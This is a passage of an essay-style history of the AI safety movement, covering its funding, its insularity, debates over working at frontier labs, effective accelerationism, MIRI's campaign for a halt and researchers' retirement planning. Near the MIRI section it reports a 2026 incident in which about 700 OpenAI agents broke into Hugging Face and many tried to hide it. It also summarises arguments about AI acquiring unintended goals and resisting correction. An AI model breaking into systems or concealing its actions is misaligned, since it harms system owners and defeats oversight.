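These figures overstate the programmes' effect, because most applicants already want to work in the field and some would have entered it anyway. If that is true of half the people a programme counts, then spending $40,000 per person counted amounts to $80,000 for each career changed. A fair test would compare accepted applicants with those the programme narrowly rejected.

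Salaries depend mostly on the employer. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic offered researchers well over $300,000 plus shares. Fortune (2024) reported packages of up to $10 million for experienced AI researchers and engineers. A year later Altman claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People can now become rich working on the Singularity Institute's old problem, so it is harder to tell what they believe from the job they choose.

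Philanthropists gave AI safety between $110 million and $130 million in 2024. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Early that year it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research. Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments have also become funders. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute and its partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, opened a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment.

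Anthropic's founders and employees may soon outspend all other AI safety donors. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all seven founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. If each founder were worth $5 billion, for example, the founders' pledges would total $28 billion, more than 200 times what philanthropists gave AI safety in 2024.

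The founders' pledge isn't yet a donation, and it doesn't commit them to spending the money on AI safety. Because the value of the shares depends on Anthropic's success, an independent group that relies on such gifts would have a financial reason to hope the company does well, even if the group's job were to criticise it. Earning to give once meant that a banker paid for safety research with money from an unrelated business, whereas a donor at an AI company earns the money by building the technology that the research is supposed to make safe.

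### Ahmed's study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues connected with Princeton studied how people in this field form their beliefs. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists the colleagues as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Their paper appeared in 2024 in an issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. The editors discussed that issue with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

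Ahmed's group treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They did not survey its members or test its claims. They described its ideas and examined four of its activities:

- career advice and discussion on web forums
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive
- research papers on safety
- competitions with cash prizes

They found that these activities reinforce each other. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and choose a job on their advice. She might then write papers for the same forums, and her work could help persuade other students. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take the community's assumptions with them. The researchers considered this influence important because governments had begun to ask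 the community for solutions.

Most newcomers to such a community don't have time to check a long argument about superintelligence, so they ask what people they respect think of it. People in every science do this to some extent. It is riskier in a field where no one can check the most important prediction, because a respected person may be wrong without anyone finding out.

The concentration of funding makes this worse. Coefficient Giving has supported 80,000 Hours, MATS and many of the nonprofits that hire MATS graduates. A newcomer who hears the same opinion from her careers adviser, her mentor and her employer may think three people have confirmed it independently, even though one funder's judgment of what is promising helped select all three. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because researchers who want grants have a reason to study what the funder finds interesting,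 and those who find that work uninteresting leave.

Some quantitative evidence suggests that the community is closed, although it covers only published papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, using keywords to separate work on safety from work on AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

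The separation is less complete than the first figure suggests, because about half of the authors with at least two papers used keywords from both fields. The two fields seem to share more subjects than co-authors. The study also leaves out papers that were not published at a conference, and safety researchers post many of theirs directly online.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for independent checks. None cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, which would still be low for a field that hopes to guarantee that a disaster never happens.

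Insiders have made similar complaints. FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with researchers who listed insularity, too much theory and too little independent thought among the community's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual world, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Peer review might well have rejected the whole subject in 2005, but it might also have made people define their terms earlier.

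Ahmed's study gives outsiders a reason to check the community's claims individually rather than treat agreement among its members as strong evidence. This does not show that the community is wrong about AI. Doctors also rely on trust, shared training and a few large funders, and they are right that vaccines work.

### Whether to join a frontier company

In 2004 a Singularitarian who wanted to help build AI safely had one obvious employer, which had almost no money. Twenty years later the best-paid jobs were at companies whose leaders thought their products might be catastrophic. People who shared this concern disagreed strongly about whether to take those jobs.

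80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes a careful case for taking some of these jobs. A safety researcher inside a company can study models unavailable to outsiders, with far more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Someone who writes the rules for releasing a model can talk to the people who must follow them. An information security expert can stop thieves from copying the model, which is useful however responsible the company is.

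The same guide cites Anthropic as evidence that one company can improve others. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which tied safety measures to how dangerous its models became, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. Employees influenced other companies by working at the frontier. But a company can rewrite a self-imposed policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, and copying a policy doesn't establish that any rival became safer.

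Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues that restraint by one company would achieve little. Many of Anthropic's rivals don't believe in the risks, and they would be pleased if it withdrew because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He thinks Anthropic can do more good by developing safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt. He is probably right about how the rivals would react, but every company can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

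One argument against joining an AI company is that most of its employees do work that brings more powerful AI closer, such as training larger models, selling products and raising money. 80,000 Hours considers this a strong argument, and advises readers to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI development. Even safety research can speed it up. The human feedback method that Christiano helped to develop made models easier to control, but it also made them much more useful, which attracted customers and investors. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people disagree about which research has done so.

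Some people reply that one employee makes no difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities would add only 1/6,000 to the field, while the skills and contacts that person gained could matter far more to safety. This arithmetic is correct for one person, but a thousand safety-minded people who accepted the argument would enlarge the field by a sixth.

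A related argument is that someone else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this weak, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and if the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so a refusal would set them back somewhat.

Faster progress might sometimes be safer. If researchers pause while chips keep improving, they may later be able to build a much larger model all at once, leaving everybody less time to adapt. Some people therefore prefer steady progress now to a sudden jump later. 80,000 Hours notes that Altman weakened this argument in OpenAI's case by pursuing huge investments in computing, which would make the later jump larger.

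The events at OpenAI gave the sceptics their best evidence. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days after employees threatened to leave. Safety-minded people had hoped that staff could use such threats to restrain a company. In spring 2024 several senior members of the "superalignment" team left, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it.

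Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that these events made 80,000 Hours more cautious. In its 2023 guide, the organisation wrote that "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risk, but it changed "many" to "some" in the revised version. It still held that a job at a frontier AI company could be the best choice for certain people.

The same departures also gave some reason for optimism. Jan Leike, one of the superalignment team's leaders, moved to Anthropic to do much the same work, and Fortune saw his move as a sign that a reputation for safety was becoming an advantage in recruiting. If good researchers leave careless companies for careful ones, executives have a commercial reason to be careful. But both companies were trying to build AGI, so this pressure only works if Anthropic really does behave differently.

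Divided loyalty is harder to see than acceleration, and the person who has it may be the last to notice. A new employee makes friends at work, hears good arguments for the company's plans every day, and receives shares over several years. After two years she may sincerely believe the risks are smaller than she used to think. She may have learned something or just adapted to her surroundings, and both would feel the same to her. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep friends elsewhere, save enough money to quit, and check whether their job has gradually turned into a different one.

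Until May 2024, OpenAI used employees' shares to pressure them into signing agreements not to criticise the company after they left. Kokotajlo resigned that spring without signing, and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Most people would find it difficult to give up so much for the right to speak, so the prospect of losing money can discourage criticism even without a contract.

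Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about the risk that AI might seize power, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, though he supported limits on AI development and regarded the danger as very serious.

Readers discussed whether Carlsmith should accept shares in Anthropic. One thought that people in his position should be as visibly free of conflicts of interest as possible. The counterargument was that a warning is more believable from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. That is true of warnings, but if Carlsmith said that Anthropic's models were safe, the shares would be a reason to believe him less.

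The advisers have conflicts of interest too. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that he is married to Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The disclosure is to its credit, and the guide is hardly an advertisement for either company. Still, a young engineer who wants disinterested advice on whether to work at Anthropic will have trouble getting it from the best-informed people in the field.

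People can also work on AI safety outside the AI companies. Governments now employ people to test advanced models, and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. These jobs pay less and offer less access, but staff can publish bad news about a model without hurting their own employer. The mistakes that researchers named in interviews by FAR AI include both supporting the leading AI companies and calling for an unhelpful pause, which suggests that the community is far from agreement.

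More recently, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* has told people already working at frontier companies that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. Its examples from OpenAI include staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. It also names two people who gained expertise at OpenAI and went on to use it elsewhere. Jade Leung did governance work there before becoming chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

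## 2022 to 2026: Whether to hasten, secure or stop

In 2000 the founders of the Singularity Institute wanted superintelligence to arrive soon and to be safe, and they expected a single project to build it. By the mid-2020s the people who inherited their ideas were divided over both aims. Effective accelerationists wanted companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Others, including a few who still called themselves Singularitarians, wanted to keep building it but put much more effort into steering it. Yudkowsky and MIRI, the institute he co-founded, wanted governments to stop the work.

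### Effective accelerationism

Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, a hostile account of the movement, traces the word "accelerationist" to Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which used it for revolutionaries who want to raise their society to a higher level with technology. In 2010 the critical theorist Benjamin Noys applied it to French philosophers of the 1970s who, as he read them, wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. Marx had similarly told an audience in Brussels in 1848 that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. Silicon Valley's accelerationists also want capitalism to go faster, but they welcome the future they expect it to bring.

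Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon started from a physics hypothesis that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into structures that absorb and release more of that energy. He saw living things, markets and civilisations as such structures, and thought intelligence helped them absorb and release more energy. On this view, the universe tends towards growth, and people should help it along. The founders also said they had no special loyalty to biological minds.

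Adevărul's *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a Romanian opinion piece, describes accelerationism as a new religion in which progress becomes almost a moral duty and the slogan is "Accelerate or die". The physics is a poor basis for such a duty. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but nobody concludes that we should burn forests. And if the universe guaranteed growth, growth would not need a movement to promote it.

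Supporters of e/acc have better arguments that do not depend on thermodynamics. One is that delaying AI kills people. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which names Beff Jezos among its patron saints, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that letting people die by holding back AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". Yudkowsky made almost the same argument for speed in 2000, and both versions leave out the people whom a bad superintelligence would kill.

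Accelerationists fill this gap by denying that a sudden takeover is possible. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot 2026) says that he read Yudkowsky and used to expect AI to improve itself explosively. He changed his mind after starting comma, a company that makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers sent the wrong parts, and chips warped in the oven. He adds that a ship from China takes three weeks however clever its owner is, and that a factory takes three months to make a chip even though people do very little of the work. This is the most useful argument for effective accelerationism, though Hotz does not call himself an effective accelerationist in the post.

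Worley's model of a processor that redesigns itself shows how much difference this makes. It allowed an unlimited number of doublings in two years. If a factory also needs three months to make each generation of chips, the time for *n* doublings is just under

24 + 3*n* months.

With these delays, ten doublings take about four and a half years instead of two, and the number of doublings in any period is finite. So Hotz is right that physical delays would prevent the explosion in Worley's model. But ten doublings still make the processor a thousand times faster, and its speed would then double every three months. People would have years rather than days to react. The model also leaves out software improvements, which don't require building a factory.

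Hotz's other argument is about power, and responds to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an international consortium controls advanced AI. He regards this as world government with science-fiction features. He would rather everyone owned an AI that runs on their own machine, obeys them and never refuses a request. It would find the cheapest hotel without favouring a company's partners, or remove the advertisements from a Kindle. Hotz says it would also help its owner kill a stepmother or hide a wife's body.

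He is right to worry about a few companies or officials deciding what everyone else's software may do. Somebody has to control a system that can refuse its users, and that person may be no wiser than they are. But his examples also show why other people have a stake in the argument, since a perfectly obedient AI protects its owner from Amazon but does nothing for the stepmother. Supporters usually reply that her own AI would defend her. That depends on whether attack or defence is easier, which was also the main point in dispute between Yudkowsky and den Otter in 2000.

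Most e/acc supporters have had to change very little about how they live. They put the label in their profiles, argued online, and went to parties in San Francisco. Many already worked in technology companies and continued to do so. Verdon founded Extropic, a company that designs chips to compute with the random fluctuations of electrons, and whose name recalls the Extropians' term "extropy". Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opponents of strict AI laws launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. The committee probably influences the speed of AI more than anything people have done under the name of e/acc.

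Far more people follow the subject than act on it. The Reddit forum r/singularity had more than three million members by 2025, about three thousand times the number of people who work full-time on AI safety. Enthusiasts who found it too gloomy could move to r/accelerate, a much smaller forum whose moderators exclude people who want to slow AI down. Joining a forum takes one click, and many members may never come back, so membership is a sign of curiosity about the singularity but almost no evidence of commitment. By contrast, Yudkowsky once asked applicants to his mailing list for time, brains, influence or money.

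### Wood, Goertzel and building it well

David Wood, the British futurist with "singularitarian" on his business card, is cautious about AGI. Transpolitica published his answers to a series of doubts about it. He argues that AGI is possible because the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that it might arrive within a few decades. He thinks the first company or army to have it might dominate all the others. He also thinks its makers would find it very hard to control, and that the result could be either terrible or wonderful.

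To show that experts can be wrong about dates, Wood recalls a 1902 interview in which the physicist Lord Kelvin said that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic 17 years later. The example is a good answer to people who are certain that AGI is centuries away, but it is no reason to expect AGI soon, since other technologies, such as fusion power, have taken much longer than their supporters predicted. Wood accepts this, and says that nobody can rule any date in or out.

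He spends more effort arguing against the hope, which Yudkowsky held in 1997, that a superintelligent machine would automatically be good. He says that clever people are often wicked, and that an AGI might work out an ethics of its own in which humans matter about as much as ants do to a builder. Even if a perfect AGI would protect us, he argues, the first real one may have faults, and a company in a hurry might deliberately remove its ability to refuse a harmful order. Hotz, by contrast, wants an AI that cannot refuse.

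Wood's seven-point summary of the Singularitarian stance does not commit anyone to building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with nearly all of it and still demand a ban. Wood's stance is therefore a set of beliefs about what is at stake, closer to Plus's old definition than to Yudkowsky's. His activism consists mostly of talking and writing. He chairs London Futurists, a discussion group, and wrote *The Singularity Principles* (2022) on how to manage the technology before it arrives, because he thinks fighting an AGI afterwards would be like chimpanzees trying to displace humans. He admits that only a small minority share his stance, and blames this partly on the hype and distortions around the subject.

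Ben Goertzel is still trying to build artificial general intelligence. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, an online market where AI programs offer their services to people and to each other. It records transactions on a blockchain so that no company has to run it. A sale of its digital tokens raised about $36 million within minutes. In 2024 SingularityNET combined its token with those of two other projects under the name Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Goertzel's research group is also rewriting OpenCog to run on this kind of decentralised network.

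Goertzel thinks that a mind's upbringing shapes its values. If thousands of people in many countries build an AGI and teach it through useful work like medicine and education, he expects it to care more about them than an AGI trained in secret by a corporation or an army would. He repeated this argument in 2025 against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The argument develops his 2010 plan for artificial toddlers and depends just as heavily on the AI growing up slowly.

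Decentralisation would protect the world from a tyrant who owned the only superintelligence, but much less from a mistake that everyone's copy shared, as the Sysops in den Otter's majority would have. It also removes the option of pausing, which Goertzel wanted to keep in 2010, because nobody can switch off a network designed to have no owner the way a company can switch off its servers. The problem has not yet arisen, because the most capable systems of 2026 come from a handful of large companies.

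In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum and had given MIRI several million dollars' worth of it in 2021, proposed a compromise called "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc. People would speed up work on technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, air filters and software without security holes. These would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, but they would do little to stop a mind that could find an attack nobody had thought of.

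### How MIRI came to oppose building superintelligence

MIRI stopped expecting to build a Friendly AI before it began calling for a halt to AI development. After 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematics of reliable reasoning, and in late 2020 it told supporters that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem in time. He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", which he measured by how much they improved the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

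Because dignity is measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival, a person with very little hope still has a reason to go on working. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Raising the chance from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%. Both earn about the same dignity, although the second saves 17 times as many lives on average. Yudkowsky preferred this measure because he had seen frightened people talk themselves into desperate schemes that needed several unlikely things to go right. People who only want to improve the odds a little have less reason to do that.

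In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban and argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had turned to policy and public communication, and wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

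A founder of the movement was now trying to prevent what he had founded it to bring about. Yet he had kept a surprising number of its premises:

| Question | The founders, 2000–2001 | MIRI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can technology create superintelligence? | Yes | Yes |
| Could an AI improve itself very fast? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a good superintelligence be worth having? | Yes | Yes, eventually |
| Would everyone share the same fate? | Yes | Yes |
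| Where do an AI's goals come from? | Its programmers design them | Training produces them, and nobody can read them |
| Can a careful team make the first one safe? | Probably | No, with today's methods |
| What is likely to kill everyone first? | Nanotechnology | Superintelligence |
| Can governments stop it? | Not for long | Yes, if the great powers agree |
| Should the general public be involved? | Preferably not yet | Yes, urgently |

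In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares explain the change shown in the fifth and sixth rows. Yudkowsky once expected to write a seed AI whose goals he could describe in its code. Engineers now build an AI by choosing a procedure that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system's answers score well. They can see the scores and the numbers, but they cannot look up the system's goals.

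The book compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar gave them energy. Their descendants still like sweetness, and now make sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, a system that learns to please its trainers may come to want something that merely went together with pleasing them. The difference would hardly show while the system was weak. But a superintelligence could get exactly what it wanted, and the authors think people would not survive this, because very few of the things it might want would require us to stay alive.

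Critics reply that engineers have far more control than evolution did. They can test a model, look inside it to some extent, and retrain it when it misbehaves. This is a fair objection to the analogy, and that control explains why today's systems usually do what their users ask. The objection is weaker against the rest of the argument. Yudkowsky has held since 2002 that the method has to work the first time on a mind that can resist correction, and that success on weaker systems may not carry over.

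Soares thinks the public has now seen part of this. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. On a podcast described in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), he said the incident gave him hope because, as far as anyone knows, it did no lasting harm. The attack is good evidence that agents can pursue aims their makers did not intend, but it does not establish that a more intelligent system would kill everyone. People who expect companies to learn from small accidents can also cite it.

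MIRI's view of governments changed partly because training a leading model now takes buildings full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find these buildings, because they use as much electricity as a city and their chips come from very few factories. Legislators therefore no longer face Dan Fabulich's problem of outlawing debuggers. A ban would be impossible if one genius could build the first superintelligence on a laptop, but it is at least possible if that takes such a building.

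The book wants the limit to be very low. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 in one place without international monitoring. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If eight of them run all year at 40% of that speed, they perform

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³ operations.

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, so the eight chips would need about 200 years. Better methods would make the limit less strict than it seems. If researchers halved the computation required every year, the same eight chips could train such a model in about ten weeks after a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to forbid research into more efficient AI. Yudkowsky has abandoned the principle of nonsuppression more completely than any other part of his old programme.

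He still wants greater intelligence, but he and Soares would prefer to get it by making people smarter, perhaps by genetic methods, until some of them can solve the problem. Children with improved genes would need about 20 years to grow up. By the break-even rule for people now alive, a 20-year halt is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 13 percentage points. For someone who thinks the risk is 15%, the halt would have to remove almost all of it, but for him and Soares, who think the risk is far higher, it would have to remove only a small share.

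### The campaign for a halt

Soares left Google in 2014 to work on mathematics at MIRI. He is now its president and spends much of his time trying to persuade people. He puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%. He compares his confidence to that of someone watching an amateur play Magnus Carlsen at chess, sure who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate. But he does not think the game has to be played. He said that with an unlimited budget he would buy the chip supply chain and refuse to sell.

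He told the same podcast that he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if people there were trying to build a superintelligence and had a real chance of succeeding. He compared this to American strikes on Iranian uranium plants. He meant the comparison to make such strikes sound ordinary, but it also shows the main danger of the policy. A government that bombs another country's computers has to be right about what those computers were doing, and the other country may have nuclear weapons.

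According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares would stop developers from training general-purpose systems but allow narrow ones, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. Most people would accept the principle, but it is harder to apply than it was ten years ago because scientists now use general-purpose models for much of their work. Lawmakers would have to decide how general a cancer model may be, and laboratories with promising models would ask for exceptions.

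Other campaigners try to persuade the public. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers write to legislators, hand out leaflets, and protest outside AI companies. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike in front of Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same at Google DeepMind's in London. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 100,000 people signed, but signing takes only a minute, and very few people have given up much for the campaign.

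The demand had reached Congress by late 2026. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview programme on the subject, cites a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in the notes to an episode with two laid-off Hollywood producers (Shapira, *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*). He also asks listeners there to donate to PauseAI's American branch on Giving Tuesday. Sanders told CBS that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which Brühl, in *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*, takes as a sign that a worry effective altruists promoted for years has become mainstream.

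In WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), nearly all of a panel of experts from several fields thought that commercial pressure would soon end a halt. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged the public to put pressure on politicians instead of leaving the matter to the companies. The panel's doubts apply mainly to a voluntary pause. A treaty with inspectors would change what is profitable, which is why MIRI asks for one, but governments would have to agree on it while each suspected the others of cheating.

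The best case for stopping is that if the danger turns out to have been exaggerated, humanity can start again having lost only some years, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of going ahead if the danger was real. This applies Bostrom's old argument from astronomical waste to policy. The argument is convincing for a short halt. The longer the halt has to be, the more the argument depends on governments being willing to end it, and the more people die waiting who would rather have taken the risk.

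### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote in a thread on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

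Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they were in a race because they trusted nobody else to win it responsibly. He told WIRED that his colleagues spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time". He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was afraid that it would have to later. He also thought that people sometimes exaggerated the threat from China or from rival companies as an excuse for going faster.

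Coxon's shares in Anthropic would have vested after six months, so he gave them up by leaving when he did. This is good evidence that he meant what he said. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* points out that he still held shares in OpenAI. These would probably lose value under the temporary ban he proposed, so they hardly count against his sincerity. He could report what researchers say in private, but however sincere he was, he had no better way than they did of knowing whether a future system will be lethal.

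Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by confirming that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his estimate that the chance of this happening within a decade is more than 10%. He thought that present models posed little danger, but said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though he and the researcher who resigned agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, so the disagreement over working at AI companies cannot be only about how large the risk is.

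Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead, and later said he was very glad that Coxon had ignored him. Two days after the thread, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that several other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since spoken publicly about the danger. Employees who wanted to slow down could also sign a 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is less risky than resigning, and leaves employees in a position to organise.

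Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it moves, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right.

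At least in words, this was a long way from the race that Coxon had described. But the two steps that would slow anyone down depend on other people, and each company can truthfully say that it is waiting for the rest. Outside evaluators are still useful because they can tell the public how dangerous a model is, and any later agreement would need people who can check whether the companies are keeping to it. Amodei's essay moved the companies closer to the campaigners, but he still wants the industry to build superintelligence, only more slowly, while MIRI wants nobody to build it with anything like present methods.

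### Saving, studying and having children

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how they were planning for old age. Several newspapers retold their answers, including Mint, in *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*:

| Person | Chance of disaster | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% of extinction within ten years | Has paid nothing into his pension for a decade |
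| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time on planning for retirement |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% over several decades | Saves more than he used to |
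| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Thinks extinction possible but preventable | Has changed nothing |

Headlines about the subject have mostly featured Soares. In August 2025, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* repeated Soares's remark to The Atlantic that he did not expect the world to be around, and reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a similar expectation. But four of the six people in the table, including the most pessimistic, are still saving or plan to.

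Soares and Yampolskiy make an interesting pair, because their estimates are much closer than they look. If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of extinction in ten years means a chance of about 6.7% in each of them. Over a century, the chance of surviving is then

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%,

which is Yampolskiy's figure. On that assumption, one man's forecast implies the other's, and yet Soares saves nothing while Yampolskiy saves the maximum.

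Both can defend what they do. A yearly risk of 6.7% more than cancels the 5% or so that shares might earn after inflation, so on average Soares would get less use from money he saves than from money he spends now. Yampolskiy is planning for the worst case in which he survives. He says that if he has one chance in a thousand of reaching old age, he would prefer not to be poor when he does. He gives up little by saving, since he is a well-paid professor who avoids luxuries. How people prepare for retirement therefore depends on their income and temperament as well as their forecasts, so their beliefs about AI can't be inferred from their savings.

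Gleave's plan is cleverer than either. He is less afraid of extinction than of losing his livelihood to AI. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, he has bought shares in companies that rent out AI computers or make memory chips, and keeps about half his investments in broad global funds. The shares should be worth a great deal if AI destroys his job, and if AI disappoints, he has many years of salary to make up for the losses. The plan fails if shareholders in AI companies also end up with nothing, and it gives him a financial interest in the growth of an industry he worries about. Yampolskiy avoids that by refusing to invest directly in AI laboratories, according to *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα.

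Elon Musk also tells people not to worry about saving, for the opposite reason. He expects AI to make everything so plentiful that nobody will need a pension. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, replied that more wealth does not guarantee everyone a share. Optimists and pessimists who decide not to save will both be in trouble if the world stays much as it is.

Six people chosen by a journalist are not a representative sample of their profession. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Even if all of that risk fell within the next 50 years, it would add about 0.1% a year, which is less than a 40-year-old's ordinary risk of dying. Someone who accepts that estimate has no reason to change a pension plan. Opinions on the risk vary widely,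 and the people who rearrange their lives are among the most worried.

Students have more to gain or lose from a change of plan because they have more of their working lives ahead of them. Forbes reported in 2025 that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was afraid that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Nikola Jurković, a recent Harvard graduate, gave a career reason for leaving early. If AI will soon do everyone's job, he argued, each year at university is a year taken from a short career. If careers end in 2035, a student who spends two more years studying from 2025 gives up a fifth of their remaining working time. If careers don't end then, a person without a degree may earn less for another 40 years. Students can reduce that risk by taking leave that allows them to return.

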